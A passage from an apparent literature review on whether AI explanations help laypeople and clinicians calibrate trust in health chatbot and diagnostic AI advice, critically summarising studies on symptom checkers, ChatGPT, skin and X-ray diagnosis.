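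Five other studies come closer, or at least deal with the same questions in health. In the nearest, *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021), a simulated chatbot made a diagnosis and explained it. *Generative AI in healthcare* (Wang, Legg and colleagues, 2026) also gave laypeople reasons for medical answers, in scripted replies attributed to ChatGPT. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) put passages of an AI's text in bold, which resembles word highlights but doesn't explain how the AI works. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested right and wrong chatbot advice without explanations. The most distant study, *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026), is a survey about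 a proposed system that would classify patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals.

| Study, nearest first | Participants | What they saw | Wrong advice? | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodcock and colleagues | 750 UK adults | One of two diagnoses, with one of three explanations or none | No | Trust in the explanation |
| Wang and colleagues | 98 UK adults | Diagnoses from ChatGPT or a doctor, with a reason, a confidence figure or neither | No | Trust, privacy, intention to use |
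| Ahmed and colleagues | 338 students and 563 crowd workers | A right or altered AI text, with or without bold passages | Yes | Trust |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland | 10 right and 5 wrong chatbot answers | Yes | Accuracy, willingness to follow |
| Alamoudi and Solaiman | 60 adults, nearly all graduates | Questions about a proposed system | No advice at all | Preferences and expected trust |

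Studies can measure whether users' trust is calibrated only if they include wrong advice. The two studies closest to a direct test include none, so they can measure only how much users trust the advice.

### Whether explanations raise trust

In Alamoudi and Solaiman's survey, 82% of respondents expected explanations to raise their trust, and about 84% thought it important to understand why the system had classified a review as positive or negative. The most popular format was text combined with visuals or keywords (45%), followed by text alone (27%), highlighted keywords like LIME's (20%) and graphs alone (8%).

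The respondents were not typical patients, since 95% had a degree and 70% reported at least intermediate knowledge of AI. Most had never used a similar system. They readily endorsed explanations when asked about them directly, but few brought them up in answers to open questions. Asked what would attract them to the system, only eight of the 60 mentioned explanations or transparency, while 18 mentioned ease of use. Asked what would put them off, 18 named inaccuracy and four named opaque or overly technical explanations.

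#### A diagnosis with and without reasons

Woodcock and colleagues tested the effect of giving people an explanation. The participants, none of whom had symptoms, each watched a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning a patient with head pain. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine, which affects about one person in seven, or temporal arteritis, a rare disease that needs urgent attention. It then gave one of three explanations or none.

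| Explanation | Migraine | Temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential symptoms | Slow-onset headache, nausea | Severe pain at the temples, painful scalp and jaw |
| Similar cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had migraine | 8,217 people with these symptoms had temporal arteritis |
| What would change the diagnosis | Without nausea, it would be a tension headache | Without scalp and jaw pain, it would be migraine |

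The list of influential symptoms is roughly a LIME explanation written as a sentence. Real products already use this format. Woodcock and colleagues looked at ten commercial symptom checkers, and the explanations they found either named one or two symptoms or gave the number of similar cases.

However, the researchers chose the symptoms in the video themselves, picking those a doctor would consider most telling, instead of taking them from a classifier. This made the explanations medically sensible, whereas LIME can also report that a chatbot relied on the word "hi". The experiment therefore tested a better explanation than many that LIME would produce for a real classifier.

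Even so, it had no clear effect. Participants answered 12 questions about whether they believed the explanation, would act on it, found it satisfying and understood it. For migraine, the type of explanation made no significant difference (*P* = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, *P* was 0.09, meaning that differences this large would turn up about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect, which is above the usual limit of 5%. A modest effect could still exist, because with about 95 people per version for each disease, the study was likely to detect a difference between two versions only if it was at least 0.4 standard deviations.

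Woodcock and colleagues put more weight on comparisons between the two diseases. Ratings of the symptom explanation differed significantly between migraine and temporal arteritis (*P* = 0.001). People seemed to have more faith in it for temporal arteritis, perhaps because scalp and jaw pain are more distinctive than a headache with nausea. But the diseases also differ in how serious they are and what the patient should do, and the ratings differed between them even without an explanation (*P* = 0.006). The paper also computes these scores separately for each type of explanation, in a way that makes every type average zero, so the scores can't show whether any explanation did better than none.

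The participants' comments are more useful for designers. Of the 195 people who commented, 59 worried that the chatbot might have missed a more serious disease. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that an explanation should address the diseases the user already has in mind. LIME can do this only for intents on the chatbot's list, and a user with a fever may be worried about a disease that isn't on it.

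Both diagnoses were correct, so agreeing with the advice was always the right decision. In the migraine group, 58% agreed that the patient should follow it, compared with 71% in the temporal arteritis group. The remaining doubt was under-reliance. Woodcock and colleagues take it as evidence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically, but the experiment did not test whether the same people would have accepted wrong advice just as often.

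Two other symptom-checker studies share some of these limits. In *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers*, Tsai, You and colleagues (2021) tested a COVID-19 checker with three types of explanation on 20 people in a laboratory and found that explanations improved the user experience. According to Electronics360, a trade publication, users also felt more confident in the recommendations, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Medical Xpress (2022) describes an experiment in which 152 people used an anxiety-assessment chatbot and rated its transparency and their trust in it. The chatbot gave explanations about anxiety but did not explain how it had reached its assessment.

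#### ChatGPT as a doctor and as an assistant

Wang and colleagues found larger effects, in both directions. Their 98 participants, who had an average age of 25 and were mostly women, read 12 scenarios. In six, ChatGPT introduced itself as "your personal doctor" and made a diagnosis. In the other six, it introduced itself as "your healthcare assistant" and commented on a doctor's diagnosis. It gave a reason, said it was "81% sure", or did neither. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5, along with the conditions in each pair of scenarios.

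| Role of ChatGPT | No explanation | "81% sure" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | 2.85 (chickenpox, eczema) | 2.85 (COVID-19, infected cut) | 2.66 (type 2 diabetes, pregnancy) |
| Explanation assistant | 2.75 (multiple sclerosis, stroke) | 2.89 (psoriasis, asthma) | 3.14 (rheumatoid arthritis, sleep apnoea) |

Compared with no explanation, giving a reason lowered trust by 0.19 points when ChatGPT made the diagnosis, but raised it by 0.39 points when ChatGPT commented on a doctor's diagnosis. Both differences were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should match the explanation to the AI's role and avoid overly detailed justifications when the AI makes the diagnosis.

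This is hard to accept because the conditions, shown in brackets, differ from cell to cell. Trust may have been lower for diabetes and pregnancy than for chickenpox and eczema because of the cases themselves. In the pregnancy scenario, a 19-year-old who feels sick and has gone off cigarettes is told she is probably pregnant. ChatGPT's reason also mentions nicotine withdrawal, which might well make a reader justifiably less certain. With only two scenarios per cell, one unusual case can shift the average.

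The privacy ratings are consistent with this. When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, perceived privacy was 4.02 without an explanation and 3.79 with a reason, although the two versions did not differ in what they said about the user's data. Wang and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations can seem intrusive. But an unexpected pregnancy is also more private than eczema, and people who disliked a scenario may have rated it lower on every question.

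The replies in the assistant role differed in more than the reasons they gave. In the sleep apnoea scenario, ChatGPT agreed with the doctor, suggested avoiding alcohol before bed and described a breathing device that the doctor might prescribe. For multiple sclerosis, it only confirmed the diagnosis in one sentence. The practical advice or the friendlier reply may explain the higher trust. The confidence figure came from a study of ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical exam, so it was the same in every scenario and gave no information about the particular case.

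None of the scenarios presented a diagnosis as wrong, so we can't tell whether the 0.19 drop in trust improved or worsened calibration. Wang and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, and people who have used newer chatbots since then may answer differently.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

Denecke and Gabarron tested how well laypeople judge a chatbot's advice without an explanation. They used an AI tool to write three conversations about each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. One answer in each set of three was wrong. Participants said whether they thought each answer was accurate and whether they would follow it.

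| Problem | Judged the right answers accurate | Judged the wrong answer accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 79% and 87% | 27% |
| Rash | 65% and 86% | 22% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 80% and 70% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 73% and 76% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 75% and 62% | 17% |

Overall, people judged right answers accurate 75% of the time and wrong ones 23% of the time. If judging an answer accurate counts as accepting it, discrimination (*d*′, the measure from the previous section) is about 1.4. This is good for people given no explanation, but accepting nearly a quarter of the wrong answers would be dangerous for someone with chest pain.

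Some errors were more obvious than others. The wrong heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, and 11% accepted it. The wrong headache answer suggested eye strain or dehydration, which sounds more reasonable, and 36% accepted it. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect for conditions widely known to be risky, such as chest pain. Their figures don't support this for chest pain, because more people accepted the wrong answer about it than the wrong answers about heartburn or a rash.

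The design probably made the errors easier to spot than they would be at home. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and in the paper's numbering, the second scenario in each group of three has the wrong answer. If the survey followed that numbering, participants read each wrong answer just after a right one about the same type of problem. The researchers decided themselves which answers were right or wrong, and no clinician checked their labels.

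The study also varied whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative. Averaging the published scores for each combination gives these figures, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Answers | "The chatbot sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident wording (5) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right, tentative wording (5) | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong, confident wording (3) | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong, tentative wording (2) | 4.1 | 3.7 |

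The wording hardly affected how confident the chatbot sounded, but accuracy did, perhaps because people heard less confidence in answers they disbelieved. They were also more willing to follow the tentative wrong answers than the confident wrong ones. The two tentative answers were about chest pain and headache, while the three confident ones were about other problems, so the topic could explain this difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that words like "probably" will protect users, since "It's probably just eye strain" may be more persuasive than a flat denial.

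Disclaimers, such as a statement that the advice doesn't replace a medical opinion, didn't consistently affect whether people would seek a second opinion. The share who would do so ranged from 50% to 89% with a disclaimer, depending on the scenario, and reportedly from 41% to about 88% without one, though the 41% doesn't fit the paper's other figures for neutral and negative answers. Only one of the five wrong answers had a disclaimer, so this study can't separate the effect of disclaimers from that of accuracy.

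#### Bold type on the errors

Ahmed and colleagues used errors that were harder to find, and gave some participants help finding them. Each participant saw a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. The AI's version either preserved the medical content or contained deliberate changes to critical details, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Some participants saw key passages of the AI's version in bold. In the second experiment, the bold passages in the altered versions included all six errors.

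Participants also answered questions about their *learned dependency*, meaning how habitually they relied on generative AI. People with high dependency trusted the texts more overall, but their trust depended less on whether the text was right. In the second experiment, which used crowd workers and a scale from 1 to 5, the regression gives

extra trust in right texts = 0.203 − 0.459 · (dependency − average dependency)

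People one point below the average dependency trust the right texts 0.66 points more than the wrong ones. At the average, the difference is 0.20. One point above the average, it is −0.26, which would mean that these people trust the wrong texts more. That is hard to believe and may come from fitting a straight line to the data.

The first experiment, with business students, reports a difference of 2.107, compared with 0.203 in the other experiment, but the two figures are probably not comparable. According to the paper, dependency was measured relative to the average in both experiments. However, the first estimate is so imprecise (1.34 to 2.88) that it looks like the difference for a dependency of zero, which isn't possible on a scale that starts at 1. If so, the difference would be 0.91 points for a dependency of 3 and 0.11 for a dependency of 5, which seems much more plausible. Either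 way, the difference shrinks as dependency rises.

The bold type had no significant effect on average trust in either experiment (*P* = 0.70 and 0.76). It also didn't significantly reduce the loss of sensitivity among people with high dependency (*P* = 0.94 and 0.24). Ahmed and colleagues conclude that highlighting is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

This conclusion is reasonable for people who depend heavily on AI, but the published regressions don't include a simpler test of whether bold type helped people in general tell right texts from wrong ones. Average trust wouldn't show this. If bold type raised trust in right texts by 0.2 points and lowered trust in wrong ones by 0.2, calibration would improve but the average would stay the same.

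The bold passages also differ from LIME's highlights in several ways:

- The experimenters chose the passages for their medical importance, not for their effect on a classifier's output.
- The bold type was on the AI's answer. LIME's highlights are on the user's message, so they could never mark an error in the answer.
- Participants had the original instructions next to the AI's version, so they could compare each bold passage with the truth. A chatbot user has nothing similar to compare a highlight with.

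In these respects, the bold type was more likely to help people notice wrong advice than LIME's highlights would be in a chat window. Because it failed anyway, highlights seem less likely to work as a safeguard. But LIME's highlights could still help users see that the chatbot has misread a message, a kind of error that Ahmed and colleagues didn't test. Bold type is also common in medical leaflets, so participants may not have taken it as a prompt to check anything.

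Ahmed and colleagues measured participants' dependency on AI rather than assigning it, so their experiments can't show that using AI a lot makes people less critical. People who find medical texts tedious might both use AI more and read less carefully. In the first experiment, the answers about trust and dependency also overlapped so much that the two scales may have measured nearly the same thing.

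### Why the results differ

Some of these results seem to contradict each other. Most people expect explanations to raise their trust, yet giving reasons had no clear effect in one experiment and had opposite effects in another. Laypeople recognised most of the wrong answers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, but barely reacted to errors in Ahmed and colleagues' second experiment.

Woodcock and colleagues argue that people need an explanation only when they don't already understand the diagnosis, which would explain why reasons made no difference for migraine. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They never tested whether explanations had a larger effect for temporal arteritis (*P* = 0.09) than for migraine (*P* = 0.65), and the separate *P* values don't establish that. The idea also fits only half of Wang and colleagues' results. Reasons were associated with higher trust for rheumatoid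 arthritis and sleep apnoea, which many laypeople know little about. But they were associated with lower trust for well-known conditions such as diabetes and pregnancy, where they should have made no difference.

Denecke and Gabarron found no link between trust and health literacy, but this is weak evidence on whether knowledge helps users judge a chatbot's advice. They measured literacy by asking people how confident they were about understanding health information, and they analysed trust in right and wrong answers together. A well-informed person should trust the right answers more and the wrong ones less, and the two effects could cancel out.

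**The system's role.** Woodcock and colleagues' chatbot also made a diagnosis, but giving reasons didn't clearly lower trust in it. Their experiment is the better test of what a reason does, because it kept the disease the same while varying the explanation. The drop in trust that Wang and colleagues found is therefore more likely due to the different medical conditions than to the system's role. Wang and colleagues' assistant also had the advantage of always agreeing with a doctor. VIRA doesn't diagnose anyone, but it lacks this advantage because it has no doctor's opinion to agree with.

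Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about 2.0 points on Denecke and Gabarron's seven-point scale, or a third of its range. In Ahmed and colleagues' second experiment, they differed by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or 5% of its range. This is probably partly because the heartburn advice to "just ignore it" is easier to reject than a changed detail in a page of discharge instructions. A health chatbot can make both kinds of mistake. An answer to the wrong question may be as obvious as the heartburn advice, while an outdated dose in a stored answer is more like the changed details in the discharge instructions.

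The choice of survey questions also affected the results. Only one of the four trust questions in Ahmed and colleagues' second experiment was about the accuracy of the AI's output. Two were about AI tools in general, such as whether participants trust them, and reading one bad text may not change anyone's answers to those. The other studies measured trust in different things. Woodcock and colleagues measured trust in an explanation, Wang and colleagues measured trust in ChatGPT, and Alamoudi and Solaiman measured trust in a system that participants had only read about. People could find an explanation convincing without thinking the chatbot was more reliable.

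The difference between measuring attitudes and measuring behaviour can't explain the conflicts between the five studies, because all five recorded only what people said. The closest they came to measuring behaviour was asking whether participants would follow the advice, or whether the patient should. Participants judged someone else's symptoms or imagined ones, got no reward for being right, and didn't have to decide whether to call an ambulance. Someone who rates "it's probably just eye strain" as inaccurate in a survey might still want to believe it when the alternative is going to hospital.

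## Experiments on AI decisions shown with explanations, in text tasks and in diagnosis

The chatbot studies in the previous section recorded what people said about advice. Other experiments have recorded what people decided after seeing an AI's answer that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. None of these experiments involved a health chatbot, but some highlighted words as LIME does, and others asked people to make a diagnosis.

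### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an early experiment in which crowd workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The experiment used 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that crowd workers had made up. The AI was a support vector machine whose only input was which words a review contained. It correctly classified 87% of 320 reviews held back from training.

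Each participant judged 20 of these reviews, and 80 participants saw each version of the display. They earned 5 cents per review, plus a 2-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the review. Others also saw its ten most heavily weighted words highlighted, but not the classifier's answer. Other groups saw the answer alone, with an explanation, or with a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate.

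People who saw only the review were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Explanations without the AI's answer helped slightly. The answer alone raised accuracy to roughly 62%, and adding the accuracy statement raised it to about 75%. Adding an explanation instead of the accuracy statement had a similar effect.

This looks like a success for explanations, but people could have done equally well without understanding them. If someone accepts the classifier's answer with probability *a*, whether it is right or wrong, then

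accuracy = 0.87 · *a* + 0.13 · (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.83, accuracy is just under 75%. Lai and Tan found that people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so they weren't accepting at random. But someone who accepted every answer without reading the reviews would have scored 87%, better than any group. In this experiment, anything that made people follow the classifier more often was likely to improve their accuracy.

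### Tasks where the AI is no better than people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same problem in other studies that had reported benefits from explanations. These are four of their examples:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews (another study by Lai's group) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
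| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The second row closely replicates the first. In every row, the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it was no longer the best strategy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written reasons for the logic questions. A comparison group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who co-wrote the LIME paper, was on the research team.

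On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But showing explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This often raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

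A pilot study with 150 crowd workers and 50 beer reviews compared highlights for only the sentiment the AI had predicted with highlights for both sentiments in different colours, which made criticism stand out even when the AI had called a review positive. The two-sided highlights made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but the one-sided highlights produced better accuracy overall. In the main study, the team tried showing both sides only when the AI had low confidence. There were signs that this helped people agree with the AI at the right times, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy. Explaining both a chatbot's chosen intent and the runner-up would involve a similar trade-off.

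The highlights in Lai and Tan's experiment and in the beer pilot came directly from the weights of linear classifiers, so they correctly showed which words mattered to the model. Unfaithful explanations therefore can't account for these results. For a neural network, LIME can only approximate which words matter. Making LIME's explanations more faithful would help developers, but it probably wouldn't stop users from following wrong answers.

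### Skin diagnosis by laypeople

On 4 August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study that tested explanations on laypeople, medical students and doctors. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiments in detail. The published version has a different title, but its main figures are the same, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

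The 623 laypeople each saw 12 photos and decided whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). For each participant, the AI was right about ten photos and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction in one of four forms: with a confidence figure only, with a heatmap of the important parts of the photo, with similar photos, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed compared with deciding alone, in percentage points.

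| Form of the advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every form helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both cases. Their overall advantage was not statistically significant, but they did significantly more harm than the plain prediction when the advice was wrong (*P* = 0.035).

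Because there were only two possible answers, lower accuracy when the advice was wrong means that more people accepted it. Compared with the plain prediction, the written explanation raised acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 6.5 points. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. But the written explanation does more harm than good if following wrong advice is more than about 3.7 times as bad as rejecting right advice (5 × 4.8 / 6.5).

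Most of the overall improvement came from harmless moles. Averaged over all four forms, accuracy rose by about 6 points overall and by 11 for moles. Since half of the photos showed melanomas, accuracy for those must have risen by about 1 point. The AI therefore did little to prevent the more dangerous mistake of judging a melanoma to be harmless.

#### Why the written explanations were persuasive

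Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, laypeople trusted its advice more with a low-quality written explanation than with a low-quality heatmap or set of similar photos. They seem to have responded more to the text's fluency than to its information about the photo.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it cited real medical criteria for features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation noted that one half didn't match the other. A layperson can see in the photo that the mole is slightly uneven and wrongly believe that this confirms the diagnosis, because they don't know how uneven a harmless mole can be.

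Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. They also used GPT-4V's first explanation for each photo, unedited, so more cautious explanations might mislead people less.

The team also looked at "deferential" participants, who were wrong both times the AI was wrong. They had been right 65.8% of the time without help, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but their definition creates part of the difference. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance of getting both photos the AI got wrong wrong as well, while someone who guesses has a 25% chance. Some participants may therefore have counted as deferential simply because they were bad at the task.

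### Doctors and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of looking at photos of 34 skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points when they had its help.

Wrong advice had almost no effect on clinicians' accuracy. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes the lead author's reasoning that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas laypeople may use the same AI explanation to form an opinion.

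Expertise probably does protect doctors from wrong AI advice, but this result is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so they couldn't fall nearly as far as laypeople, who started at about 70%. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can also follow the AI's wrong advice without becoming less accurate. A better test of resistance would count how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer.

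The team also tested 320 medical students on the same task, to compare people with different levels of training. The share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (*P* = 0.037). This comparison is fairer, but it has the same problem with the definition of "deferential", because a student who can't recognise a disease will fail when the AI is wrong, whether or not they follow its advice.

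*Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a multicentre trial in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

Zewe also reports that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. In the preprint, the plain prediction raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.268), so the study doesn't establish that explanations made physicians less accurate. Physicians were better at judging when they were right with written explanations than without AI. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

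### When the explanation is better than the advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, examined how the quality of an explanation matters. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 20 X-rays with AI advice alone, 20 with advice and a heatmap, 20 with advice and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right in 70% of cases. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

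Three experienced radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. This is separate from whether the advice is right, since an explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. The table shows the four combinations, with "more correct" and "less correct" meaning the upper and lower halves of the ratings.

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
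|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Can reveal the error | Can make people doubt good advice |
| Explanation more correct | Can make the error convincing | Can support good advice |

Accuracy was similar across the four conditions overall, but differed when the team separated right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps. Wrong advice was especially misleading when it came with a more correct written explanation. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

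Participants did about 6 points better with written explanations than with the other two kinds when the advice was right but the explanation was less correct. This fits the idea that the text made them agree with the AI more, even when the explanation was flawed.

When the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice, showing both the text and the heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone. When the two didn't match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A developer can't show only matching explanations without knowing which advice is wrong, and a developer who knew that could correct the advice instead.

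Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to choosing a display. On average, they ranked written explanations highest and heatmaps lowest. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both used the same classifier. They may have relied on the text too much because they overestimated the AI behind it.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

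In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when they made a hard answer easy to check. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced it. Explanations may help medical experts in a similar way, because experts can check them against what they know.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave predictions alone (*P* = 0.013). The benefit was unrelated to their experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found a weak correlation (0.2) between experience and the benefit from explanations among 116 clinicians. The clinicians in that study saw plain predictions in the second phase and explained ones in the third, so practice may have contributed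 to the benefit.

The most detailed evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. It gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct.

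| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses (first one counted) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4, but it doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors, since they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of their advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason step by step.

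The paper's two analyses to separate these effects gave mixed results. When the team adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage over the plain diagnosis (*P* = 0.016). But the reasoning had no significant effect when the team kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. The second analysis leaves out the cases in which the format made the biggest difference to GPT-4's answer. The reasoning may well help experts, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

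The list of five diagnoses led the radiologists to follow the AI's first choice much more often when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem to cover every possibility. This is a concern for chatbots that show a menu of likely intents. A user whose question isn't on the menu may pick the closest option, so the choice to reject them all, which VIRA offers, should be easy to see.

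### Showing confidence instead

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a confidence figure worked about as well as an explanation, and it is shorter. This supports using the simpler display, but doesn't show that it prevents over-reliance. In the skin study, laypeople who saw only a prediction and its confidence still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy studied both accuracy and trust calibration in the income task listed earlier. People were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Because the AI was ten points more accurate than people working alone, they still had little chance to correct it.

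People also find percentages difficult to use. Lai and Tan varied the accuracy they claimed for their classifier and found that participants were not sensitive to the figure. Participants followed the classifier more often with an accuracy statement than without one, even if the statement suggested that the classifier performed poorly. Wording such as "5 out of 10" instead of "50%" helped somewhat. The figure described the whole classifier rather than a single answer, but a percentage on each chatbot reply could have the same effect. If users take any number as a sign of reliability, "55% sure" could make them more willing to follow the advice.

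Confidence figures also can't reveal an outdated answer, because an intent classifier's confidence covers only the routing.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to ask people to commit to a decision before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues tested this with half of their participants. The other half saw the advice immediately, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

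In most groups, more people were deferential when the advice came first. Among laypeople, the average increase of 8.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. Even doctors may be less likely to catch errors if they see a fluent explanation before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI reports the same finding for the published study.

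Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's advice. However, once everyone had seen the advice and made both decisions, the order did not significantly affect overall accuracy for laypeople (*P* = 0.65) or physicians (*P* = 0.57). Deciding first may reduce deference to wrong advice, but people may also hold on to their own mistakes.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but had little benefit afterwards. Both findings could be right, because an early suggestion has more influence, which helps if the suggestion is good and harms if it is bad. The best order would then depend on how accurate the AI is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

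Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also takes time and effort. A radiologist can write down a diagnosis first, but a chatbot user with a tight throat after a vaccination should not have to answer "What do you think is wrong?" before seeing the ambulance number. For less urgent questions, making undecided users guess could give them a wrong idea that they are reluctant to drop.

*Beyond AI advice* examines collecting people's judgments independently and combining them with the AI's, to avoid influence in either direction. It uses the 1,600 judgments from Lai and Tan's participants who had no help from the classifier. The method could suit a clinic where several doctors review a case, but it is less useful to someone alone at home, who has no procedure for combining their judgment with the chatbot's.

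### Users who can't check the medical advice

Chatbot users judging medical advice are like the laypeople in the skin study. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a fever after their second jab to rest at home, and explains that fever is a normal immune response. The user can confirm that they have a fever, just as the participants could see that a mole was uneven. But neither observation is enough to show that the advice is safe, and the user may not know what else to check. Written medical reasons are therefore particularly risky for these users, even if they help radiologists.

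It is less clear how much LIME's highlights would influence chatbot users. Heatmaps, the closest equivalent in the skin study, changed laypeople's decisions only slightly more than the prediction alone. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, highlighted words made people accept more wrong answers, but those words were evidence for the answer. A highlighted "delicious", for example, is a reason to think that a beer review is positive. A highlighted "fever" in the user's own message is no evidence that the advice about fever is right, so it may persuade users less. It could also persuade them more, since they have nothing else to judge the advice by. Only an experiment with a chatbot could show which is true.

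When users check a restated question against what they meant to ask, they are more like the physicians, who compare an AI's diagnosis with their own. They have also, in effect, decided first, because they knew their question before the chatbot replied. The benefits found for experts may therefore carry over to checking whether the chatbot routed the question correctly, even for users with no medical training.

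However, a user who sees from that check that the chatbot understood the question may become more willing to believe its answer, even if the answer is outdated.
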